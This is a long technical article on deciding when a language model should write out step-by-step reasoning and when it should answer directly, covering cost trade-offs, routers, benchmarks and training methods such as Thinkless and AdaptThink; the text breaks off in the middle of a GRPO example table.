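# Deciding When a Language Model Should Reason Step by Step and When It Should Answer Directly

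## Direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and the choice between them

A large language model can answer a question directly or write out intermediate steps first. Writing the steps often turns a wrong answer into a right one, but it takes more time and money. On many questions the steps make no difference to the answer, and on a few they lead to a wrong answer where a direct one would have been right. Whoever runs the model therefore has to decide how much it should write before answering, either once for all questions or separately for each one. Researchers and AI companies disagree about what information to base that decision on.

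The pieces of text are called *tokens*, and each is a word, part of a word or symbol from a fixed list. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the length of that list as 151,669 for Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. A model writes its tokens one at a time, each depending on everything before it, so a longer reply takes longer. It also costs more, because companies charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. The tokens in intermediate steps are charged at the higher price. OpenAI bills them as output even though its customers never see them, and says a response can contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them.

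A *direct answer* is a reply without written intermediate steps. *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, or simply *reasoning*, means the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The name comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* shows a model answering the same question both ways. The question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The model's direct answer was 27. With reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The two prompts differed only in the solved example placed before the question, which gave just the result in one prompt and included two lines of working in the other.

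The steps help because they become part of the text from which the model produces its next token. When the model reaches the addition, the result of the subtraction is already in that text. Wei and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. Models that wrote a row of dots in place of the steps did about as well as with direct answers, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered and not just the extra computation that more tokens allow. Steps written after the answer did not help either, which suggests that their position mattered and that the worked examples did more than bring relevant knowledge to the surface. Both tests used 2022 models that imitated examples in a prompt, so they are weaker evidence about current models, whose developers train them to reason.

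### From a prompt to a setting

At first, users got models to reason step by step by prompting them. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, which more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and were less accurate than when they answered directly.

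A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". The sentence raised one OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It lowered the same model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 68.8% to 64.6%, so whether the instruction helped depended on the task.

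In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and so makes them more frequent. On a demanding US mathematics exam for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. However, human raters did not prefer an early version of o1 on some ordinary language tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January 2025, describes this kind of training. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the reward depended on the final answer and its format. The model learned to backtrack and correct itself even though nobody graded its reasoning steps.

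These were separate reasoning models, so a user who also wanted quick replies had to keep a second model. A *hybrid model* can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) presented the first hybrid model on the market in February 2025, which let users choose the mode and limit the number of reasoning tokens. Qwen3 brought the same switch to downloadable models that spring.

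*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes the switch in Qwen3, which writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. When the user turns reasoning off, the software inserts the two markers with nothing between them, and the model goes straight to its reply because it was trained on many such cases. This switch makes hybrid models useful for research because the same model supplies both answers, so a difference in accuracy cannot come from a difference between models.

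A model may still write out some of its working when reasoning is turned off. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B used an average of 153 tokens per GSM8K problem with reasoning off. That is far more than a bare number needs, so the visible replies probably included some working. The method used to suppress the steps also matters. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 21 open models that handle images and video, 13 of them with an official reasoning mode, and compared turning the mode off with leaving it on but cutting the reasoning to zero tokens. For several of the models, the second method gave accuracies 2.0 to 6.4 points lower. A measured gain from reasoning can therefore depend on what the experimenter counted as a direct answer.

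Many current models have a graded setting, *reasoning effort*, with levels such as low and high that influence how much the model reasons. Some of the strongest models no longer allow reasoning to be turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for no reasoning, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, still accepts them. Claude Fable 5.2 also has no option to turn reasoning off. For such models the choice is between less reasoning and more, and the argument below still applies if "direct" means the setting with less reasoning.

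### The decision rule

The benefit of turning reasoning on varies widely. In *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3-8B was about equally accurate on GSM8K with and without reasoning once the token limit reached 2,048, but reasoning raised its average use from 153 tokens to 744. *Sanzaru* (2026) found a large benefit for another hybrid model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, in a game where teammates with different information must deal with a bomb. The model succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with reasoning off and 59.7% with unlimited reasoning.

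A rule for choosing has to set the improvement against the extra cost. For a question q, the model should reason when

p_reason(q) − p_direct(q) > λ (c_reason − c_direct)

Here p_reason(q) is the probability that the model answers q correctly with reasoning, and p_direct(q) is the probability that it does so directly. The numbers of tokens in the two kinds of reply are c_reason and c_direct. The factor λ (lambda) is the smallest increase in the probability of a right answer that justifies one more token. The left-hand side is the *gain from reasoning* for that question and model.

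The rule follows from scoring each option by its accuracy minus λ times its cost, taking the higher score and rearranging. The survey *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues) gives this score as the general form of the problem solved by a *router*, which is any component that chooses the mode, effort level or model for each question. *Route to Reason* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a router to predict the accuracy and token count of every option, and its objective is total accuracy minus λ times total tokens. *R2-Router* (2026) weights quality by 1 − λ and cost by λ, which is the same rule with an exchange rate of λ/(1 − λ). The survey also lists delay and energy use as possible costs, and using them changes only the unit of λ.

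One can choose λ from the value of a right answer or from a budget. If a right answer is worth $1 and output tokens cost $40 per million, λ is 0.00004 per token, and 1,900 extra tokens are worth their cost only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 7.6 percentage points. If a right answer is worth 10 cents, the threshold is 76 points. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a budget and looks for the highest accuracy within an average cost limit. λ is then the rate at which accuracy would rise if the limit were raised slightly. In practice one would rank the questions by accuracy gain per extra token and use reasoning from the top of the list down until the budget runs out. λ is the gain per extra token at the last question that gets reasoning, so a tighter budget means a higher λ.

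The rule uses neither complexity nor difficulty. *Surface complexity* covers the features visible in a question's text, such as its length, topic words, symbols or the number of steps it mentions. *Difficulty* is how often models fail the question, which nobody can know without results. The two are easy to confuse, and the survey by Varangot-Reille and colleagues does so by defining a query's complexity as an estimate of its difficulty. Either may correlate with the gain, but it takes experiments to find out. The gain is zero for a long, technical question that the model answers correctly in both modes, and also for a research problem that it fails in both. The apples question is short and easy for a child, but the model that Wei and colleagues used answered it correctly only when it reasoned step by step.

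The gain from reasoning depends on the model as well as the question. Zhang and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3 as judges that had to pick the better of two responses, with reasoning on and off. Choosing well between the modes helped larger models less, because their direct judgements were already better.

### Four outcomes and an invented example

If a model answers every question in a test twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once directly, each question falls into one of four groups: right either way, right only with reasoning, right only with a direct answer, or wrong either way. Zhang and colleagues sorted their judges' verdicts this way. They concluded that the direct answer is preferable when both modes have the same outcome, because it takes less computation, and that choosing well between the modes can improve accuracy only when the outcomes differ.

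Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to answer 1,000 questions. A direct answer uses 100 tokens and an answer with reasoning uses 2,000.

| Direct answer | With reasoning | Questions | Gain from reasoning | Cheapest option that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | 0 | Direct |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | +1 | Reasoning |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | −1 | Direct |
| Wrong | Wrong | 170 | 0 | None |

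Always answering directly gets 630 questions right, or 63%, for 0.1 million tokens. Always reasoning gets 800 right, or 80%, for 2 million.

An *oracle router* is a hypothetical router that is given every outcome in advance and picks the successful option that uses the fewest tokens. If no option succeeds, it picks the direct answer, which uses only 100 tokens. It therefore uses reasoning on 200 questions and answers the other 800 directly, reaching 83% accuracy with 0.48 million tokens. This is more accurate than always reasoning, because it directly answers the 30 questions that the model gets right without reasoning but wrong with it. It also uses less than a quarter of the tokens. Compared with always answering directly, the oracle uses 1,900 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, while always reasoning uses about 11,200.

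No real router can count on reaching the oracle's figure. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so a single run does not reveal the probabilities in the decision rule. If a model gets a question right half the time in either mode, the gain is zero and a router will be right 50% of the time whichever mode it picks. An oracle that sees one independent run of each mode will find a right answer 75% of the time. Part of the gap between the oracle and other methods is therefore due to chance.

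The word "oracle" also has more than one use in the literature. *HRBench* (2026) uses a definition close to the one above. It labels each question with the mode that gives correct answers with the fewest tokens on average, and trains routers on those labels. The oracle in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) instead picks the best model and prompt for each benchmark. It scores 0.796, against 0.776 for the best single configuration. Choosing separately for each question could add more than this 0.020 difference.

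The *random mix* is at the other end of the scale. It sends a fixed share of questions to reasoning at random, with the share set so that it uses as many tokens in total as the router under test. In the example, matching the router's 0.48 million tokens means sending 20% of the questions to reasoning. A random 200 questions will include, on average, 40 that only reasoning gets right and 6 that only a direct answer gets right. This adds 34 right answers to the direct policy's 630, for an accuracy of 66.4%. A router that uses the same number of tokens is therefore worth using only if it scores above 66.4%. Beating the direct policy's 63% is not enough, since a router could do that just by using more tokens.

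The same calculation applies to any router that sends 200 questions to reasoning. If it finds half of the 200 questions that need reasoning and otherwise picks only questions that both modes answer correctly, it reaches 73%. Now suppose a router recognised difficulty perfectly and sent the 200 hardest questions to reasoning. These would include the 170 that both modes get wrong, where reasoning gains nothing. At best, the remaining 30 would all need reasoning, and the router would reach 66%, slightly below the random mix. It would do better with other invented numbers, so the example shows only that a perfect measure of difficulty can still be a poor guide to how much reasoning helps.

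Published random baselines do not always use the same number of tokens as the router they are compared with. Pan and colleagues compare their router with one that picks a model and a prompting strategy at random. The random router answered 69.5% of questions correctly at about 1,272 tokens each, and theirs answered 82.5% correctly at about 1,091. The mismatch does not weaken this result, because their router was more accurate with fewer tokens. If it had used more tokens than the random one, we could not tell how much of its advantage came from the extra tokens.

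### Four views

All of this assumes that the outcomes are known. In practice, the two probabilities have to be estimated before the money is spent, and the four views differ on how to do that. The first view is that a question's wording, topic and form show whether reasoning will be worth its cost before any answer is generated. The second is that the model has the relevant information and should decide how much to reason on each request, as Anthropic describes its current models doing. The third favours *escalation*, which means trying the cheap option, inspecting the result, and moving to the expensive option if the result looks wrong. The fourth uses average results over a whole workload to choose one setting for everything, without information about individual questions.

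## The view that the question itself shows whether to reason

In the first view, a small program called a router sits between the user and the model. It reads the question and picks a mode before the model has written anything, then passes both to the model.

The main attraction of routing by the question alone is that it takes little compute. A router reads the question once and returns a label or a score, whereas a model that reasons writes hundreds or thousands of tokens one after another. The classifier in the best-documented example has about 150 million parameters and can run on an ordinary processor, while the model it directed has 30 billion. Escalation uses compute on a first attempt even when that attempt fails. Someone who rents a model through a company's interface usually cannot train it to decide for itself when to reason, but can still put a router in front of it.

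A separate router is also easy to inspect because it can log every decision with the reason for it. An operator who finds that legal questions get poor answers can look up how the router handled them and change the setting for that subject alone.

There is also some reason to expect the question's text to be informative. *When to Reason* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases its router on earlier findings that chain-of-thought reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic and does little for questions of knowledge. If these findings hold, recognising a maths problem helps predict how much a model will gain from reasoning.

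### Hand-written rules

The simplest routers add up points. LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to many companies' models, includes a router that scores each prompt on seven features. LiteLLM's *auto routing* documentation lists their weights: 0.30 for code, 0.25 for words that suggest reasoning, 0.25 for technical terms, 0.10 for length, 0.05 for signs of a simple question, 0.03 for multi-step phrasing and 0.02 for the complexity of the question. The router multiplies each feature's score by its weight and adds the results. A total below 0.15 makes the prompt "simple", below 0.35 "medium" and below 0.60 "complex". A total of 0.60 or more puts it in the top tier, "reasoning". The operator assigns a model to each tier.

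WiLine's *litellm complexity routing* shows how the router scores real prompts. One prompt had 11 tokens, which the router counts as short and scores at −1.0 for length. No other feature matched, so the total was −1.0 × 0.10 = −0.1 and the prompt went to the smallest model. Another prompt contained code, scored 0.3 and went to the medium model. The log records the tier, the score and the features behind it, so anyone can check the decision. The router also counts the words "what is" as a sign of simplicity, so rewording a request can change which model receives it.

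The weights are a guess about which features matter. The apples problem has no code or technical terms, so it would probably fall in the lowest tier, although the 2022 model needed written steps to solve it. TrueFoundry acknowledges on its *auto routing* page that its rule-based classifier responds to a prompt's shape, not its true difficulty. The company still reports 98% of the baseline's quality on graded academic questions, at 69% less than the cost of sending everything to Claude Opus 5. These figures don't show that the rules chose well, because if the cheap model is nearly as good as the expensive one, any mix of the two will save money and lose little quality.

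LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared rules for choosing a model with a random baseline. LiteLLM ran 300 prompts through three Gemini models and had another company's model compare the answers with those of the most expensive one, the flagship. A win rate of 50% means that a strategy was as good as always using the flagship. The random baseline sent each model the same number of prompts as the rules did, but shuffled which prompts went where. The rules had a win rate of 41.5% and the shuffle 39.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. When LiteLLM paired a random prompt on which the cheapest model fell short with a random one on which it didn't, the complexity score ranked them correctly 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Sending every prompt to the cheapest model had a higher win rate than the rules, 43.7%, and cost $0.25 instead of $3.89.

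The same benchmark tested a router that learns from examples. Operators give it prompts labelled by whether the cheap model was good enough, and it compares each new prompt with them. It scored 46.8%, much better than the rule-based router at the same cost and 7.7 points above the shuffle. The shuffle was a weak baseline, which explains most of that lead. It copied the proportions of the rule-based router, which sent most prompts to a middle model that was worse than the cheapest and cost 14 times as much. LiteLLM's figures imply that a random mix of the cheapest model and the flagship would have scored about 46.2% for the same money, only 0.6 points below the learned router.

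### A trained classifier

A trained classifier, which is a small language model that has learned to sort text, replaces the list of keywords. Wang and colleagues built one for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a model that labels text, on about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. They also trained it to detect personal data and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so one stage handles all three jobs.

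A request first reaches Envoy, a program that directs network traffic. Envoy holds the request and passes its text to the router. The classifier assigns a subject, the router picks the matching setting, and Envoy forwards the request to the model. The user's software does not have to change.

Wang and colleagues describe the classifier as separating simple factual queries from tasks that need reasoning. In vLLM's *Reasoning Routing* guide, which may cover a different version of the software, the classifier only labels the query with an MMLU-Pro subject. Whether the model reasons, and at what effort, depends on settings a person has already written for each subject. If the classifier's confidence in its label is below a threshold (0.6 in the guide's example), reasoning stays off.

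In the guide's example, the operator has turned on high-effort reasoning for maths. A request for the derivative of x³ + 2x² − 5x + 7 therefore gets high-effort reasoning, and "Who are you?" gets none. Most current models could probably differentiate that polynomial without reasoning, but a research problem would get the same "maths" label. The training data don't record whether reasoning helped on any question, so the estimate of how much it helps comes entirely from the operator.

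*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a later design with thirteen kinds of signal, which operators combine into their own policies using logical rules.

### What the vLLM router was compared with

Wang and colleagues tested their router on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a hybrid model, and reported large improvements on every measure.

| | Accuracy | Average time per question | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
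| With the router | 58.57% | 13.09 s | 887.5 |
| "Direct vLLM" | 48.33% | 24.76 s | 1,722.1 |
| Difference | +10.24 points | −47.1% | −48.5% |

"Direct vLLM" means the model without a router, not the model answering without reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran the unrouted model in six ways, combining two prompts (one neutral, one asking for a chain of thought) with three settings of the reasoning switch (on, off or left unset). They do not state which of the six the "direct vLLM" row describes, or whether it is an average of all of them. According to vLLM's *reasoning outputs* documentation, Qwen3 reasons unless the request turns reasoning off, so the model probably reasoned in four of the six. The result therefore does not show that the router beat the simplest alternative, which is to turn reasoning off for every question.

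Reasoning less can raise accuracy, for example when the model skips reasoning on questions that it gets right directly and wrong after reasoning. If the baseline always reasoned, a ten-point rise would require at least 10% of questions to be of that kind, compared with 3% in the invented example above.

The low scores suggest another cause. Qwen, the developer, reports that the same model scores 69.1% on MMLU-Pro with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it scores 78.5%, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking 2507* page, which reproduces Qwen's results and gives an output limit of 32,768 tokens. Both scores in the vLLM experiment are lower than either of these, so something in the set-up lowered the model's scores. A tight limit on output length would have this effect, because a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives an answer and gets no credit, while a direct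 answer fits easily. Wang and colleagues do not report their limit, so this is a guess. If it is right, the router gained accuracy by avoiding a limit that the operator could have raised.

The router may also have changed more than the mode. In AIBrix's installation guide, *vLLM Semantic Router*, the router handles a maths question by turning reasoning on and adding a prompt that tells the model it is a mathematics expert. If the tested version did the same, some of the improvement could come from the prompt. In the version covered by the vLLM guide, the router adds an instruction to a Qwen3 request only to turn reasoning on. Since Qwen3 reasons by default, questions marked "off" would have got reasoning anyway.

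The results by subject fit this reading. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 14 subjects, by more than 20 points in business and economics, while the results in mathematics and biology were mixed. A router with one setting per subject uses that setting for every question it classifies correctly. A 20-point improvement in economics would then mostly reflect the difference between two fixed settings, and would be little evidence that the router chooses well for individual questions.

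The classifier's task was also easier than it would be in practice. It was trained on 12,000 questions, about as many as MMLU-Pro contains, and Wang and colleagues do not report holding any back, so it may have been tested on questions from its training set. Any overlap could not have raised the model's accuracy directly, because the classifier learned only the questions' subjects, not their answers. But ordinary users do not write exam questions, and the classifier may recognise the subjects of their requests less often.

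### Predicting the gain

A router can learn directly whether reasoning helps if its training data include results from both modes. In *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier called GainRouter this way. They ran each training question through a fast and a slow version of Qwen3-4B, and labelled it as needing reasoning if only the slow version succeeded and as not needing it if the fast version did. They left out questions that both versions failed, so GainRouter never learns to save tokens on questions that reasoning wouldn't solve either.

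GainRouter's input is a set of numbers that the fast model computes from the question, so it does not rely purely on the text. On OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, it scored 50.5% with 5,332 tokens per question. The slow model alone scored 50.0% with 7,075 tokens, and the fast model alone scored 25.0% with 2,668. Assigning questions to the two models at random, with the same total token use as the router, would have scored about 40%, so the choice of which questions went to the slow model clearly mattered here.

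Route to Reason, a router by Pan and colleagues, estimates both sides of the decision rule. It chooses among 24 combinations of six open models and four ways of prompting them.

For each question, the router first turns the text into a list of 768 numbers, using an existing program that gives similar texts similar numbers. It represents each model and each prompting method in the same way, from a written description, and adds further numbers that it learns from results. One small neural network takes these numbers and predicts the chance of a right answer. A second predicts how many tokens the reply will use. Repeating this for all 24 options produces a table, and the router picks the row with the best score:

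score = w × predicted accuracy − (1 − w) × predicted tokens

The weight w sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost. This is the decision rule again, with λ = (1 − w)/w.

Pan and colleagues print part of such a table for a school word problem about two cousins, and three of its rows show how the choice works. Unlike Qwen2.5-14B, QwQ-32B is trained to reason at length.

| Option | Predicted chance of a right answer | Predicted tokens | Score | Tokens actually used |
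|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, asked to reason step by step | 98.2% | 276 | 0.975 | 170 |
| QwQ-32B, asked for brief notes | 98.6% | 569 | 0.972 | 392 |
| QwQ-32B, asked to reason step by step | 99.1% | 1,132 | 0.963 | 635 |

The scores imply a λ of about 0.000025, so 1,000 extra tokens have to raise the chance of success by at least 2.5 percentage points. Moving from the first row to the last adds 856 tokens but raises the chance by only 0.9 points, less than the 2.1 required. The router therefore chose the smaller model, which answered correctly. The predictions are only rough, because all three token counts were too high and a smaller model with a predicted 94.8% chance of success got the problem wrong.

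The most relevant test used a single hybrid model, Qwen3-4B, and the router chose only whether to turn reasoning on. The model scored 73.4% with 592 tokens per question when reasoning was always off, and 82.4% with 3,113 when it was always on. Route to Reason scored 83.8% with 1,321 tokens, nearly eight points above the roughly 76% expected from choosing between the two modes at random with the same number of tokens. A much simpler router, which looks up similar past questions and averages their results, scored 80.6% with 1,419 tokens, also well above the random mix. These results are the best evidence so far that the text of a question helps predict how much reasoning will improve accuracy.

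The lead in accuracy over always reasoning is less certain. Pan and colleagues held back 630 of their 2,100 questions (30%) for their main test. If they tested the switch on the same 630, its lead of 1.4 points amounts to about nine questions and could be chance, though the saving of more than half the tokens is too large to be explained that way.

It is harder to judge how well the skill transfers to other questions. The main training and test questions came from the same four collections, which range from school arithmetic to olympiad problems. In Pan and colleagues' measurements, QwQ-32B was much better than a model without long reasoning on two of the collections and about equal on the other two. A router could therefore do well by recognising which collection a question came from. They also tested the full 24-option router on three collections that were not used to train it. It scored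 94.2% with 394 tokens per question, while QwQ-32B scored 93.7% with 1,387. That is encouraging, but the new questions were mostly easy for the strongest models, so poor routing choices had little room to lower accuracy.

### Routers in products

Companies have put the idea into products, mostly to choose between models. ChatGPT's router, which arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025, chose between a quick model and a reasoning one. The code editor Cursor first uses a "complexity predictor" to check whether a request is simple enough for a cheap model. If it isn't, Cursor says, a second step picks among the most capable models. The company argues that a router should learn from developers' real work rather than from benchmark scores.

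The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced its Auto Router on September 30, 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that runs on the company's own network and weighs the expected quality of an answer against its token cost. It scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Auto Router then chooses a model, but it does not switch reasoning on or off within one model. Its results are only indirect evidence about when to reason, because a cheaper model may know less as well as reason less.

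The four scores have different roles in the decision rule. Complexity is a proxy for the gain. Stakes are unrelated to the gain, but they affect λ because they change the value of a right answer. InfoQ reports that users of Auto Router have questioned whether the stakes score works in long agent sessions. A request to run the next command could look trivial if the only sign of danger came fifty messages earlier.

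In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. For a task that costs 30 cents with Opus 5.5, the router saves 20 cents and lowers the chance of success by ten points, so it is the better choice only if a success is worth less than $2.

### What the text has to contain

All these designs assume that the text of a question carries enough information about the gain from reasoning. A router gives the same setting to all questions that look alike in the features it measures, so it can only use the average gain within each group. Routing therefore helps only if these averages differ enough between groups.

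Suppose that the 1,000 questions in the earlier example come from two subjects, with 500 in each. The first subject contains 150 of the 200 questions that only reasoning gets right and 10 of the 30 that only a direct answer gets right. A router that turns reasoning on for the first subject and off for the second gets 770 questions right, or 77%, while a random mix with the same number of tokens gets 71.5%. Knowing the subject therefore helps, but the router still uses reasoning on 350 questions in the first subject that don't need it or that the model gets wrong anyway, and it skips reasoning on 50 in the second that do need it. Finer features could separate some of these questions if the difference shows in the wording.

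The gain from reasoning also depends on the model, which the question's text doesn't describe. LiteLLM's rules give a prompt the same score whatever models are in use. If a new model can directly answer a question that the old one had to work out, the gain falls to zero but the score doesn't change. Route to Reason can adjust, but only after someone has run the new model on enough questions to retrain the predictors. Pan and colleagues found that their accuracy predictions stopped improving much after about 5,000 training examples, so retraining needs only a modest amount of data, but it has to be repeated for every new model.

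Some requests depend almost entirely on earlier messages for their meaning. "Try again" may follow a misspelled name or a failed proof, and a router given only the latest message cannot distinguish the two cases.

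## The view that the model should decide for itself

The second view is that the model that will write the answer should choose whether to reason, because it has the most relevant information. For example, a model that receives "Try again" usually has the earlier messages too, but a router may not.

This argument is mainly about the model's ability to make the choice. The model reads the question with the same network that would produce a direct answer, so its internal numbers at that point probably partly indicate whether the answer would be right. GainRouter already uses such numbers from outside the model. A router needs new test results whenever the model changes, but if the model makes the choice, its developer can train the choice and the answers together. As the model learns to answer some kind of question directly, it can then also learn to stop reasoning about it.

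Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) write in *Thinkless* that the choice should depend on the question's complexity, the model's ability, and how much accuracy the user will give up for a shorter reply. The model may have information about the first two, but a person has to supply the third.

The model may still use its information badly. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model starts reasoning whenever a direct answer would be wrong. HRBench and other tests of models' self-knowledge, covered later, measure how well models judge whether a direct answer would be wrong.

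### Asking in the prompt

The simplest way to let the model decide is to tell it to do so in the prompt. *To Reason or Not to* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical questions, with a method called Selective Chain-of-Thought. The prompt tells the model to decide first whether a question needs reasoning, and to write out steps only if it does. Recall questions need only an established fact, such as whether a drug treats a disease, while reasoning questions involve misleading cues, multi-step calculations, the order of events or a combination of conditions.

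They tested two open models, without training them, on 6,200 questions from four collections. Three of the collections come from medical exams in Spain, the United States and India. The fourth, PubMedQA, contains yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, model chooses | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA (Spain, 244) | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% | 68.0% | +1.0% |
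| | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | −19.0% |
| MedQA-USMLE (US, 1,273) | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 64.0% | −7.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 54.6% | −14.0% |
| MedMCQA (India, 4,183) | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 56.7% | −3.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 52.7% | −23.5% |
| PubMedQA (500) | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 72.8% | +6.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 72.8% | −46.5% |

Zhan and colleagues summarise the saving as 8–47% of tokens, but only five of the eight rows fall in that range, and in two of the eight Llama used more tokens. Over all 6,200 questions, Qwen used 23% fewer tokens and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. Llama used 3% fewer and lost 1.5 points, so the prompt that was useful for Qwen was nearly useless for Llama. Qwen's 5.7-point gain on HeadQA amounts to 14 questions and could be partly luck.

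Running times fell by 13–45% in every row, even where Llama wrote more tokens. Writing more should take longer, so the times probably also reflect how the hardware handled each run. Zhan and colleagues consider token counts the more stable measure. They report no results for always answering directly, so readers cannot calculate what a random mix of direct and step-by-step answers with the same number of tokens would have scored.

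The distinction between recall and reasoning also describes only the question, not the model's ability to answer it. A question about an obscure fact is a recall question even if the model can't recall it, and some multi-step questions are easy for a strong model. A model that sorts questions this way does the same job as an outside classifier and may not use any information about its own ability.

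### Training the choice

Training can tie the choice to results. The usual method has two stages, and Thinkless is an early example. Every reply begins with a single token that marks it as short or reasoned. The first stage teaches the model to write both kinds of reply. Fang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on two answers to each question, a long one from DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small maths model, each beginning with the matching token. After this stage, the model had not yet learned which kind of reply suited which question.

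The second stage is reinforcement learning. A correct short reply earns a reward of 1, a correct reasoned reply earns 1 − γ, and any wrong reply earns −1. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the charge for reasoning. On average a short reply then earns 2p_direct − 1 and a reasoned one earns (2 − γ)p_reason − 1, so reasoning pays when

p_reason − p_direct > (γ/2) × p_reason

This resembles the decision rule in the first section, but the penalty on the right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It also shrinks as p_reason falls, because it applies only to correct replies. On questions that the model almost always fails, Thinkless gives it hardly any incentive to save tokens.

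Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, begin with a constraint instead. The model should answer directly as often as possible, as long as its overall accuracy doesn't fall below that of the original model. To make this trainable, they turn it into a score for each reply:

score = δ × (1 if direct, 0 if reasoned) + (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − reference accuracy

The reference accuracy is the share of 16 earlier attempts at the same question that the original model got right. It is the same for both modes, so reasoning has the higher average score when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than δ (p_reason − p_direct > δ). The paper sets δ to 0.05, so reasoning has to add more than five percentage points, however long it is. A direct reply earns the bonus even when it is wrong, so this objective, unlike that of Thinkless, favours direct answers on questions that the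 model gets wrong in both modes.

AdaptThink has no supervised first stage. Its starting models can skip reasoning if the reasoning block is closed for them, but they almost never do so on their own, so training would have no direct replies to learn from. To supply them, Zhang and colleagues force half of the training replies to close the block immediately and the other half to begin reasoning with a word such as "Alright". "Direct" means only that the reasoning block is empty. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model's direct replies still averaged 658 tokens on MATH500, a set of high-school competition problems. A later section discusses how incompletely some models switch.

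Training this model on about 40,000 maths problems raised its average accuracy on three test sets by 2.4 points compared with always reasoning and shortened its replies by 53%. As expected, it skipped reasoning less often on the harder test sets. It did so on 87% of GSM8K's grade-school problems, 77% of MATH500's problems and 40% of the 30 olympiad-level problems in AIME 2024.

The higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the model chose well, because training also gave it practice at maths. With δ set to zero, so that skipping the reasoning earned no bonus, accuracy rose by 5.5 points and replies still became 33% shorter. With δ at 0.1, accuracy ended 0.5 points below the original and replies were 65% shorter. The training objective sets the trade-off between accuracy and reply length, so an operator who wants a different trade-off has to train the model again.

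The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, a larger, 7-billion-parameter AdaptThink model kept its accuracy and wrote 32% fewer tokens, but it skipped reasoning on only 16% of the questions. If those questions were typical, skipping reasoning on them saved about 15% of the tokens, and more than half of the total saving came from shorter reasoning on the other questions.

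Fang and colleagues compared Thinkless with an outside router, apparently a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Thinkless was more accurate on three of four maths collections, scoring 81.8% against 79.5% on MATH-500. Its largest lead was on AIME, 27.3% against 16.7%, where it reasoned on every problem and the router chose reasoning for fewer than half. On the fourth, GSM8K, the router was more accurate and used fewer tokens. Thinkless scored 4.2 points lower on MATH-500 than the original model, which always reasoned.

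### From rewards to updates

Most of these systems learn through *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and each reply gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens in a reply more likely if the reply's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes four replies to each of two questions, and we score them using the Thinkless rewards with γ = 0.2.

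| Reply | Question A: reward | Advantage | Question B: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 (right) | +0.74 | 1.0 (right) | +1 |
| Direct | −1.0 (wrong) | −1.72 | 1.0 (right) | +1 |
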